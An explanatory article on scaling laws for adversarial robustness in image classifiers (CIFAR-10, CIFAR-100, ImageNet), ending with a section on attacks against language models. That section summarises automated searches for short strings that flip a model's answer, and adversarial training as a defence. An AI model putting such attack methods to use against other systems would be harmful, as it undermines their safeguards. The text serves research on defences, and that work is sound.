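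The most robust models lose less clean accuracy. The ten best under AutoAttack average 93.7%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. The adapted attack lowered the robust scores of two of them, both MeanSparse networks, but it doesn't affect their clean accuracy. The smallest gap of any model is 4.3 points, for a system that combines a robust network with an ordinary one.

Added images explain much of this improvement. RobustBench includes an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 for reference, with 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues' robust network of the same size, trained without added images, had 84.3% clean accuracy, 10.5 points lower. Wang and colleagues' version, trained with 20 million generated images, had 92.4%, 2.3 points below the ordinary network. It still makes about 45% more mistakes on unaltered images than the ordinary network, and the comparison slightly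 favours it because the ordinary network wasn't trained on generated images.

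## Where did the gains on CIFAR-10 level off, and why?

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has levelled off several times, but each time it rose again when researchers trained for longer, used a larger network or made better images. The record has stood at 73.7% since 2024, but no experiment has reached a point where all of these changes stop helping. The best-known estimate of a ceiling, about 90%, is an extrapolation from much smaller training runs.

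### From memorizing to underfitting

In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues had a network that classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack and failed on new ones. Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in 2023 when they trained without generated images. By the end of training the loss on the training images was close to zero, and they put the robust generalization gap at nearly 60 points. (It can't have been more than 53.5 points, because the network still got 46.5% of the test images right.)

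As Wang and colleagues added generated images, robust accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images. The gap between the two stopped narrowing at about 500,000 generated images. They published the training accuracies only as curves, but an earlier result suggests roughly how high they were. When Gowal and colleagues trained a network only on DDPM images, its robust accuracy was 58% on real test images and only about 64% even on new images from the same DDPM.

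That is underfitting, and the cause could be too few images, too little training or too small a network. Wang and colleagues' results let us tell these causes apart. All the runs in the next table used a network with 36 million weights and 1,600 passes of 50,000 images each, of which 40,000 were generated.

| Generated images available | Average times each came up | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
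| 5 million | 13 | 66.3% |
| 20 million | 3 | 67.1% |
| 50 million | 1.3 | 67.2% |

Going from 20 to 50 million images made no real difference to robust accuracy. When Wang and colleagues repeated a similar run five times, the results had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Training time mattered much more. With 20 million images, longer training added 3.6 points, 3.4 of them between 400 and 1,600 passes, after which robust accuracy levelled off too. A network with 267 million weights reached 70.7% in 2,000 passes.

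Gains levelled off at 500,000 images mostly because training was short, and near 67% mostly because the network was too small. The second finding partly revives Mądry and colleagues' 2017 emphasis on network size. Size is a good explanation when a network can't fit millions of images, although it was a poor one when the network had already fitted its 50,000.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar change across 320 models. Without generated images, robust accuracy depended heavily on the choice of loss and on whether they averaged the network's weights. With a million generated images, those choices mattered less and network size mattered more.

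### A formula for the robust loss

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tried to measure these limits together. They did more than 200 training runs, using eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million weights, and 5 to 100 million generated images. They made seven sets of images, ranging in quality from an FID of 35.5 (worst) to 1.65 (best). Five sets came from EDM with different numbers of noise-removal steps, and the other two came from the generators PFGM++ and DG. With rare exceptions, they trained each network on each image only once.

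They then fitted a formula, or scaling law, for the loss on real test images under a 40-step PGD attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first term is the loss caused by the network's limited size, and it shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The second does the same for the number of images. The last term, $E'$, is a floor that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. Image quality enters through the second and third terms:

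$$B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

In the fit, the size term has $A = 6.69$ and $\alpha = 0.24$, and the data term has $B = 9.89$ and $\beta = 0.23$. The floor $E$ is 0.48 with perfect images. Worse images raise the floor because its quality exponent $\epsilon$ is positive (0.16). They also shrink the data term because the other quality exponent, $\zeta$, is negative (−0.28), so there is less to gain from adding more of them.

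The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small, so progress requires large increases in scale. Halving the first term takes 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Doing both takes more than 350 times as much computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted five of the constants to 40 runs on DG images and the two quality exponents to runs on three EDM sets. The formula then accurately predicted the losses for two sets they had held back. It fitted poorly when they included the worst images, so they also tried a more complicated formula, which led to similar conclusions. They excluded networks with fewer than 100 million weights trained on more than 10 million good images, because small networks underfitted such large sets and did worse than the formula implied.

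### A worked example at 10²⁵ operations

Suppose someone spends $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations on training with PFGM++ images, which have an FID of 1.76.

1. Training takes about 7,822 operations per weight per image, compared with about 6 per weight per word fragment for a language model. The number is so large because an image network applies each weight at many positions in the picture, and because adversarial training with ten attack steps costs nine times as much as ordinary training. The budget therefore allows $ND \approx 1.3 \times 10^{21}$.
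2. The loss is lowest when this is split into about 19 billion weights and 69 billion images.
3. The size term is $6.69/(1.9\times10^{10})^{0.24} \approx 0.02$.
4. For these images $B'$ is 7.4, and the data term is $7.4/(6.9\times10^{10})^{0.23} \approx 0.02$.
5. The floor is $0.48 \times 2.76^{0.16} \approx 0.56$.
6. The total, before rounding the parts, is 0.61.

Almost all of the remaining loss is the floor. To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their DG runs:

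$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

A loss of 0.61 corresponds to a robust accuracy of 80%, and the floor of 0.56 corresponds to 84%. The formula therefore predicts a limit of about 84% with PFGM++ images, however large the network or the training set.

### What limits the record network?

By this formula, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images for their computing budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of the size, which reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for Wang's. Another network, trained on 300 million generated images and no real ones, reached 71.7%. With a larger computing budget, a network with 366 million weights set the record of 73.71%.

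The record network's training set is reported as either 300 million or 500 million images, and both figures are correct. Bartoldson and colleagues generated 100 million images with each of their three best generators, which gives the 300 million different images that RobustBench lists. Training went through the EDM and DG sets about one and a half times and the PFGM++ set about twice, for a total of 500 million training examples. They also mixed in one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones, so each of the 50,000 originals was used roughly 1,250 times.

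Putting the record network's size, its 500 million examples and an FID of 1.75 into the formula gives a robust accuracy of 73.5%. That is a good match, though the formula refers to a PGD attack that usually gives scores about a point higher than AutoAttack. The terms then divide up the error as follows:

| Source of error | Loss | Points of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Limited network size | 0.06 | 4 |
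| Limited number of training examples | 0.07 | 6 |
| Imperfect generated images | 0.08 | 6 |
| Floor that remains with perfect images | 0.48 | 10 |

The last row has the largest loss by far but accounts for only ten points, because the straight line reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34. That loss is above zero partly because the training used label smoothing, which teaches a network to give the correct class a probability of about 90%, so even a network that never made a mistake would have some loss.

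The second row probably reflects a shortage of training more than a shortage of data. The networks used to fit the formula were trained on each image only once, so $D$ counts both the different images and the training steps, and the formula can't separate their effects. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that, beyond about 20 million images, the number of steps matters more than the number of different images.

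A shortage of real data may account for some of the third row instead. The generators learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and with more real photographs they could presumably have produced images closer to the true distribution. On TinyImageNet, a generator trained on more real photographs was far more useful. If this shortage accounted for the whole row, more real data would add about six points on CIFAR-10.

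The table has no separate row for errors in the labels of the generated images. These errors were probably a small problem, since Gowal and colleagues lost only 2.5 points when they used a much worse classifier to label the images.

### A stalled record is not a measured ceiling

In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the 2024 network as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. The formula can explain this without assuming a ceiling on accuracy, because further progress would take so much more computation. The record run took about $1.4\times10^{21}$ operations. By the formula, one more point takes about two and a half times as much computation, and reaching 80% takes about 7,000 times as much. By Bartoldson and colleagues' estimation method, training Llama 7B, a language model from 2023, took about $4\times10^{22}$ operations. Reaching 80% on 32-by-32-pixel images would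 take some 250 times that, and few laboratories would think it worthwhile.

Cost estimates of this kind hold only for the training method behind them. Debenedetti and colleagues divided their 320 models into groups by computation, took the most robust model in each group and fitted

$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)} = 50.86 \times C^{0.01}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation. This formula has no ceiling, but it rises extremely slowly. Ten times as much computation increases robust accuracy by about 2% of its value, or 1.4 points at a robust accuracy of 60%. Their best model reached 60.1%, and they concluded that computation alone might not solve the problem.

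Wang and colleagues' results show that such a curve can be far off. Debenedetti and colleagues had trained the WideResNet-70-16 for 400 passes with at most a million DDPM images. Wang and colleagues trained the same network for 2,000 passes with better images. The curve would have predicted a robust accuracy of about 61%, but they got 70.7%. According to the curve, reaching that accuracy through more computation alone would have taken millions of times as much.

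The curve also starts too low. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce one of Gowal and colleagues' networks and got 59.9% instead of the published 63.6%, even after carefully checking their code and settings. They took this as a sign that the methods are sensitive to small details of training. The unexplained 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain from a hundredfold increase in computation on their curve.

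Bartoldson and colleagues can extrapolate more reliably because they varied image quality and used up to a hundred times as many images. But their formula could fail in the same way if someone found a better training method.

### How firm is the 90% figure?

The ceiling depends strongly on the quality of the images. Setting $N$ and $D$ to infinity leaves only the floor:

| Images | FID | Floor of the loss | Highest robust accuracy |
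|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, 7 steps | 6.79 | 0.67 | 76% |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.48 | 0.59 | 82% |
| DG | 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Hypothetical perfect generator | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

The 90% in the last row is the figure in Bartoldson and colleagues' abstract. It assumes an unlimited supply of images statistically identical to real ones. No existing generator produces such images, so the last row extrapolates image quality as well as model size and the number of images. It also assumes that the linear relationship between loss and accuracy holds far above any accuracy reached so far.

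Other formulas give different answers. The more complicated one has a floor of 0.52 for perfect images, which the same straight line converts to 87%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, which has no floor, to the lowest loss at each level of computation. For PFGM++ images at $10^{25}$ operations, it gives a loss of 0.50, which is below the floor of 0.56 in the worked example above. That loss converts to 88% accuracy, compared with 80% for the worked example's total loss of 0.61. The largest training run so far used less than a thousandth of that computation, and the experiments can't show which formula is right.

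There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the 84% ceiling for today's generators. Under the conditions that Gowal and colleagues set out, a network of unlimited size can do as well with a mediocre generator as with a perfect one. Their guarantee requires a generator that matches the true distribution exactly only when the network's size is limited. But Bartoldson and colleagues' floor depends on FID even for infinitely large networks. Both can be true if real generators miss some kinds of image completely. Otherwise the penalty for a mediocre generator should fade as networks grow, and the ceiling would be higher.

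The compute needed to reach the ceiling is even less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robustness, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited perfect images. 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do this. According to the fitted formula, that much compute would train a network of about 3 trillion weights on 45 trillion images and reach a robust accuracy of 89%.

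But the formula approaches its limit so slowly that the answer depends almost entirely on how close to that limit a model must get. With the same perfect images, $10^{25}$ operations give 86% and $10^{27}$ give 87%. Accepting a result three percentage points lower reduces the required computation by a factor of 100,000.

### Images that no longer show their class

A floor in a fitted curve might only reflect the choice of formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked for a cause in the images. The 8/255 limit is supposed to be so small that a horse still looks like a horse after the attack. If people no longer see the original class in some attacked images, then a network that classifies images as people do will give answers that count as errors.

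AutoAttack defeated the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions, then the clean ones, and marked each answer as low or high confidence. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions. The people's average accuracy was about 64% on the attacked images, about 25 percentage points lower than on the clean versions. GPT-4's accuracy on the attacked images was 44%.

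Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, and many of these images seem to show a clear example of the wrong class. The others show nothing recognisable.

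To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, they assumed that people would get all of the other 7,371 images right:

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} = 90.46\%$$

On average, a person got 1,675 of the 2,629 images right. The estimate of overall human accuracy based on this figure is very close to the 90% from the scaling law, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat the agreement as support for both estimates.

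The study establishes that this benchmark contains invalid images, but its figure of 90.46% is much less certain. It tested only three people, all from one research group, and their errors were not all due to the attack. They were 25 points more accurate on the clean versions but still made about 300 mistakes on them, against about 950 on the attacked ones. So the attack explains perhaps two thirds of the human error. The participants also saw each clean version second, which may have made it easier to classify.

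Two features of the study probably make human accuracy look too high. First, AutoAttack searched for changes that fool the network, and an attacker who could search for changes that fool people would presumably fool them more often. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't show how people would perform under attack. Second, nobody rated the other 7,371 images. If people got 2% of those wrong, the estimate would fall to 89%.

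The count of 727 could be too high or too low. If all four raters were guessing between a cat and a dog, at least two would be right in 69% of cases, and the image would count as valid. But some images may count as invalid because the original photograph was unclear. The network misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images without any attack.

The close agreement with the scaling law may be a coincidence. The 727 invalid images are 7.3% of the test set, so a network that failed only on those would score 92.7%, well above 90%. The number of invalid images can also vary between networks, because the attack produces different images for each one. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on more robust networks fooled people more often, so invalid images may become more common as networks improve.

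*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), by another group, reports some informal evidence from a lecture. The audience saw images attacked within the 8/255 limit and, choosing from a short list of classes, picked the one the attacker had aimed for. A short list makes this easier, though, and the paper gives no count of the answers.

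Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. On the remaining 9,273 images, the record network scores 79.5% and people score an estimated 96.5%. The network had got every removed image wrong, so removing them could only raise its score. The gap between the network and people is about 17 points with or without those images.

Invalid images may do harm in training as well. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that could be seen as either a horse or a dog after the ten-step attack used in training, but was still labeled "horse". Training on such an image teaches a network to call something like a dog a horse. They give only this example and don't estimate how common the problem is.

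### Does overlap between classes set a limit?

A network could in principle get a perfect score even on invalid images, because the benchmark still counts "horse" as the right answer for a horse that now looks like a dog. Giving that answer would make the network misclassify real dogs only if some of them looked the same as the altered horse. Gowal and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming that no realistic image lies within the attack limit of a realistic image from another class.

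Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, make the opposite assumption and try to calculate how much such overlap limits accuracy. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can achieve when some inputs could belong to more than one class, such as a blurred picture of an animal's back that might be a cat or a dog. A robust classifier must give the same answer throughout an image's neighbourhood. Mathematically, this resembles blurring each class over that neighbourhood, which makes the classes overlap more and raises the Bayes error.

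By one calculation, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49%. The best certified network at the time reached 62.84%. That is far above the 42% that certified methods reach at 8/255, so these figures apparently refer to a smaller attack limit.

This bound is hard to reconcile with the record network's 73.71% under AutoAttack. Zhang and Sun's argument is about the data, so it should limit every classifier's true robust accuracy, whether certified or not. Both figures could be right only if AutoAttack had missed a successful attack on at least 6% of the test images. It seems more likely that Zhang and Sun misestimated the overlap between classes, because they inferred the distribution of the classes from a limited number of images.

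## Does more data keep helping on larger datasets and in language models?

More data has also raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, but by very different amounts. In the largest experiment, adversarial training on about a billion web images brought robust accuracy on ImageNet to 71.0%, against a weaker attack than the one usually used on CIFAR-10. For language models, the main study of scale varied the size of the model and the amount of adversarial training, but not the amount of text available for training.

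### Do scarcer images mean larger gains?

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has 500 images instead of 5,000. If a shortage of data limits robustness, extra images should help more on CIFAR-100.

In an April 2026 copy of RobustBench, the best known robust accuracy was 42.66% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.7% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-100 record holder in 2023 with 50 million generated images. A MeanSparse version of that network scores 44.78% under AutoAttack, but only 42.25% under an attack adapted to it. No CIFAR-100 entry is reported to have used more than 50 million added images, whereas the CIFAR-10 record used 300 million, so the lower CIFAR-100 record may partly reflect less effort.

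The gain from adding images was about the same on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. With a WideResNet-70-16, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose 12.6 points, from 30.0% without added images in 2020 to 42.7% with 50 million in 2023. On CIFAR-10 it rose 13.6 points, from 57.1% to 70.7%. Both gains include some improvement in training methods.

Wang and colleagues also added one million generated images to each of four datasets. All the results below are for the 8/255 limit.

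| Dataset | Real images per class | No added images | 1 million generated | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | about 7,300 | 56.8% | 61.9% | 5.0 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 54.4% | 63.4% | 9.0 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 28.9% | 35.7% | 6.8 | 10% |
| TinyImageNet | 500 | 21.6% | 23.4% | 1.8 | 2% |

The baseline for CIFAR-100 comes from a slightly larger network with a better training method, so the gain measured there is probably a little too low. Even so, the datasets with the fewest images per class didn't gain the most. If we divide each gain by the starting accuracy, CIFAR-100 gains the most, but TinyImageNet, which has the same number of images per class, gains the least.

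A million extra images also help less when there are more classes. They multiply the training set by about 20 on CIFAR-10 and by about 10 on TinyImageNet, which starts with 100,000 images. The smaller multiple can't explain much of the difference, since a tenfold increase on CIFAR-10 already produced a gain of 8.4 points.

A more likely explanation is that the generator, like the classifier, had too little data. It had only 500 images of each class to learn from, so it couldn't add much. When the generator was trained on all of ImageNet, the gain on TinyImageNet rose from 1.8 points to 9.7. Extra images may well be more valuable when data is scarce, but good ones are also harder to generate.

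Real photographs avoid this problem, and they didn't help more on CIFAR-100 either. Adding them raised the robust accuracy of the 2020 WideResNet-70-16 by 6.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.7 on CIFAR-10. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the number of images per class, because the datasets differ in many other ways. With a hundred classes, more pairs look alike, such as different kinds of tree, and a small attack can more easily make a model mistake one for the other. A proper test would keep the classes fixed and vary the number of images in each.

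Clean accuracy fits the idea better. Between the 2020 and 2023 networks, it rose by 14.4 points on CIFAR-100 and by 8.0 on CIFAR-10. There was also more room for improvement on CIFAR-100. Where Bunzel could match architectures exactly, robust models were less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, by 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### Better training on the same ImageNet images

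ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet, has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks usually process them at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers per image. The usual attack limit is 4/255, half the limit on CIFAR-10, so scores on the two datasets are not comparable. One network in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) has 56.1% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Further training against the stronger attack raised the second figure only to 33.2%.

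Singh and colleagues wanted to get more out of ImageNet-1K without enlarging it. They made three changes to the training:

1. They started from a network that had already had ordinary training on the same images, instead of from random weights.
2. They added heavy augmentation, which distorts, blends and partly erases the training images.
3. They extended adversarial training from 50 passes through the data to 300.

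Many modern networks begin by cutting the image into separate square patches. Singh and colleagues also replaced this step with a few overlapping convolutions, known as a convolutional stem. The table shows robust accuracy for two small networks with this stem. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, and ViT-S is a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes words.

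| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation, 50 passes | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinarily trained network | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Add heavy augmentation | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| Extend to 300 passes | 49.5% | 48.1% |

The three changes added 12 to 14 points without any new images. The stem added another four points to the fully trained ViT-S and one to the ConvNeXt-T. Adversarial training on ImageNet is hard to start, and some runs fail completely. Starting from an ordinarily trained network helps, and it also makes heavy augmentation possible. The ConvNeXt failed to train with heavy augmentation when it started from random weights.

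This resembles what happened on CIFAR-10, where better training also added about 14 points. It suggests that the training procedure caused much of the early shortfall on ImageNet, too.

Singh and colleagues also tested their networks on larger versions of the images, which give an attacker more pixels to change. Increasing the image size from 224 to 256 pixels a side raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 56.1% to 57.3%. At 8/255, robust accuracy rose slightly at first, but at 320 pixels it was 2.5 points lower than at 224. These results show that extra pixels can help the classifier more than the attacker, unlike extra coordinates that carry only noise. They don't measure how much data a larger image requires, because the networks weren't retrained at each size.

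### Adversarial training on a billion web images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, enlarged the training set using ImageNet-21K (about 13 million images) and two web collections, LAION-400M (400 million) and DataComp-1B (about 1.3 billion).

Web images have captions instead of class labels, so Wang, Li and colleagues used the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They kept the encoder fixed and trained an image network to make its output for an attacked image match the encoder's output for that image's caption.

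To keep the computation manageable, they split training into two stages. The long first stage used small images, 84 or 112 pixels a side, and only one or two attack steps. A much shorter second stage used 224-pixel images and three attack steps. In a test on ImageNet-1K, shrinking the images to 112 pixels in the first stage cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points.

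The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet-1K at 4/255 under a 20-step PGD attack. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers of increasing size.

| Network | Largest training set | Images processed in the first stage | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 56.1% |
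| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

Only one comparison isolates the effect of more data. For ViT-L with the same amount of training, moving from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K increased the number of images tenfold and added 1.4 points. On CIFAR-10, each tenfold increase beyond the first million images added about the same, between 0.7 and 1.4 points.

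Robust accuracy rose by 15.7 points from the first row to the last. We can divide this gain into steps, from the first row to ViT-L on ImageNet-1K, then to ViT-L on ImageNet-21K, and finally to ViT-H on ImageNet-21K. The two increases in network size account for 4.4 points. More images and longer training account for the other 11.3, and apart from the 1.4 points above, we can't separate their effects using the table. These effects also seem to depend on each other, because longer training brought diminishing returns on ImageNet-1K alone. Network size and data interact too, since replacing ViT-L with ViT-H added 0.2 points on ImageNet-1K and 2.2 on ImageNet-21K.

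The last step was by far the largest. For ViT-H, using a hundred times as many images and training 6.5 times as long added 7.7 points, and Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off. But they didn't try the shorter training with a billion images, so nobody knows how much of this gain required the new images.

Their best network has about a billion weights and reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous best, with about 12 times as much computation. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, a gain of 5.0 points. Measured by the share of errors removed, the extra scale helped robustness only slightly more than clean accuracy (28% against 24%). The result isn't on the RobustBench list for ImageNet, where the top AutoAttack score in July 2026 was 62.1% and 29 of the 30 models used no extra data, according to Bunzel.

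Generated images can apparently replace the billion real web images in reaching about 71% robust accuracy. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet-1K by increasing both the number of generated images and the size of the network. They write that earlier attempts with generated images had brought limited improvements there. They also had to deal with a training loss that swung up and down and led to overfitting. Whether the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs would be enough to reach that accuracy depends on the generator's training data, as TinyImageNet showed.

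### Ordinary training on more data

Extra data helps robustness more when it is used for adversarial training than for ordinary training. Ordinary training on more images improves a network's answers on typical inputs, but an attacker looks for atypical ones. When Carmon and colleagues used their 500,000 added photographs for ordinary training, robust accuracy was zero. The effect was milder with ImageNet-21K. Singh and colleagues found no additional benefit from starting with a network that had ordinary training on that dataset, while Wang, Li and colleagues gained 1.4 points from adversarial training on it.

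*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) is about ordinary training, despite its title. It compares 36 published image models whose training sets range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. There were six kinds of change:

- random shifts in colour, contrast or brightness
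- two kinds of partly transparent geometric mask laid over the picture
- manipulations with objects from COCO, another image collection
- common corruptions such as noise and blur
- artistic versions of the same objects

None of these uses the model's gradients, and the changes can be large and visible. They test how well a model handles unusual pictures, not whether it withstands the worst change within a small limit.

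The average success rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images:

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{images})$$

But models with more training images also tend to be larger. When the fit included the number of weights, the effect of data nearly disappeared:

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{weights})$$

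A thousand times as many images lower the success rate by 9.5 points under the first formula and by 1.4 points under the second. The second formula better estimates the effect of data alone, but the two factors rise together and are hard to separate using only 36 models with different designs.

The quality of the data may matter more than the amount. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many web images nearly matched it. Size doesn't fully explain DINOv2-G's advantage, because a version with about a quarter of its 1.1 billion weights did almost as well. CLIP models, which are trained on captioned web images, mostly did worse than the amount of their data would predict. But among CLIP models with the same architecture, those with larger training sets nearly always did better.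 The study didn't measure data quality directly, so the selection of images is a plausible but untested explanation.

### Size and adversarial training in language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied Pythia language models with about 8 million to 12 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, revised for a 2025 conference). In most of the experiments, they turned the models into classifiers that choose between two answers, such as whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. The attacks searched automatically for a short string that changes the answer when added to the text.

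Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to below 20% for the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights did worse against attacks than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was picking the longer of two words.

The study can't show whether more pretraining text helps. The Pythia models were all trained on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens (word fragments), so comparing them isolates the effect of size. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, 60 times as many, but the two families also differ in design and training. Size mattered less in Qwen2.5, and Howe and colleagues suspect this is partly because of its huge training set, much of it written by larger models.

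Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more training texts, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the unaltered data. After five rounds, and only 1,000 added texts, the attacks' success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most image experiments.

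Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer attacked examples than smaller ones to become equally robust, but they needed more computation. One possible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that larger models learn more about the task during pretraining. Such prior knowledge is one way around the 2018 lower bound. Larger models might instead simply fit new examples faster.

Attackers also benefit from more computation, and at any fixed model size, doubling both sides' computation helped the attacker more. This advantage was smaller for larger models, so defenders might eventually gain the upper hand if the trend continues well beyond the sizes in the study.

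The attacked texts in these experiments correspond to the images that PGD alters during adversarial training, not to the generated images used on CIFAR-10, because each one is an existing text with an attack added. The equivalent of a generated image would be a new email or review, written by a language model and then attacked. In adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked only texts that were already in each task's training set, so their results don't show whether new texts would improve robustness further.

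Training on more attacks of one kind may also help less than training on a wider variety. After training against strings at the end of a text, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness when the string came slightly earlier, but no model reliably kept it when the string came at the beginning.

### Why the 2018 theorem doesn't apply to text

The proof for the Gaussian model needs a fixed set of allowed changes that includes small numerical shifts of a whole class. Text doesn't allow such shifts because words are discrete.

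Researchers have not agreed on which changes to a text a language model should withstand, and the number of examples needed for robustness depends on that choice. One possible set is every ten-token ending, which gives about $10^{47}$ versions of each text with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. But real attackers can also put the added tokens elsewhere or rewrite the whole request.

The theorem also assumes that every input has one correct label and that the attack doesn't change it. Howe and colleagues could guarantee this for two of their six classification tasks. For the other four, they checked a random sample by hand, since added words might in principle turn a harmless email into spam.

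When a model writes free text, a request can have many acceptable answers, so a program can't check the response against a single correct label. To test whether models refused harmful requests, Howe and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge the responses. The measured error therefore depends partly on GPT-4o's mistakes.

The worst-case theorems of 2026 are easier to apply because they allow any set of changes. If we fix the ten-token endings and two labels, they guarantee that robustness needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning needs in the worst case. But for a model with billions of weights, that worst-case number is far too large to be a useful estimate. In practice, Howe and colleagues' pretrained models needed only 20,000 ordinary examples and a few rounds of adversarial training to resist most of the attacks on several tasks.
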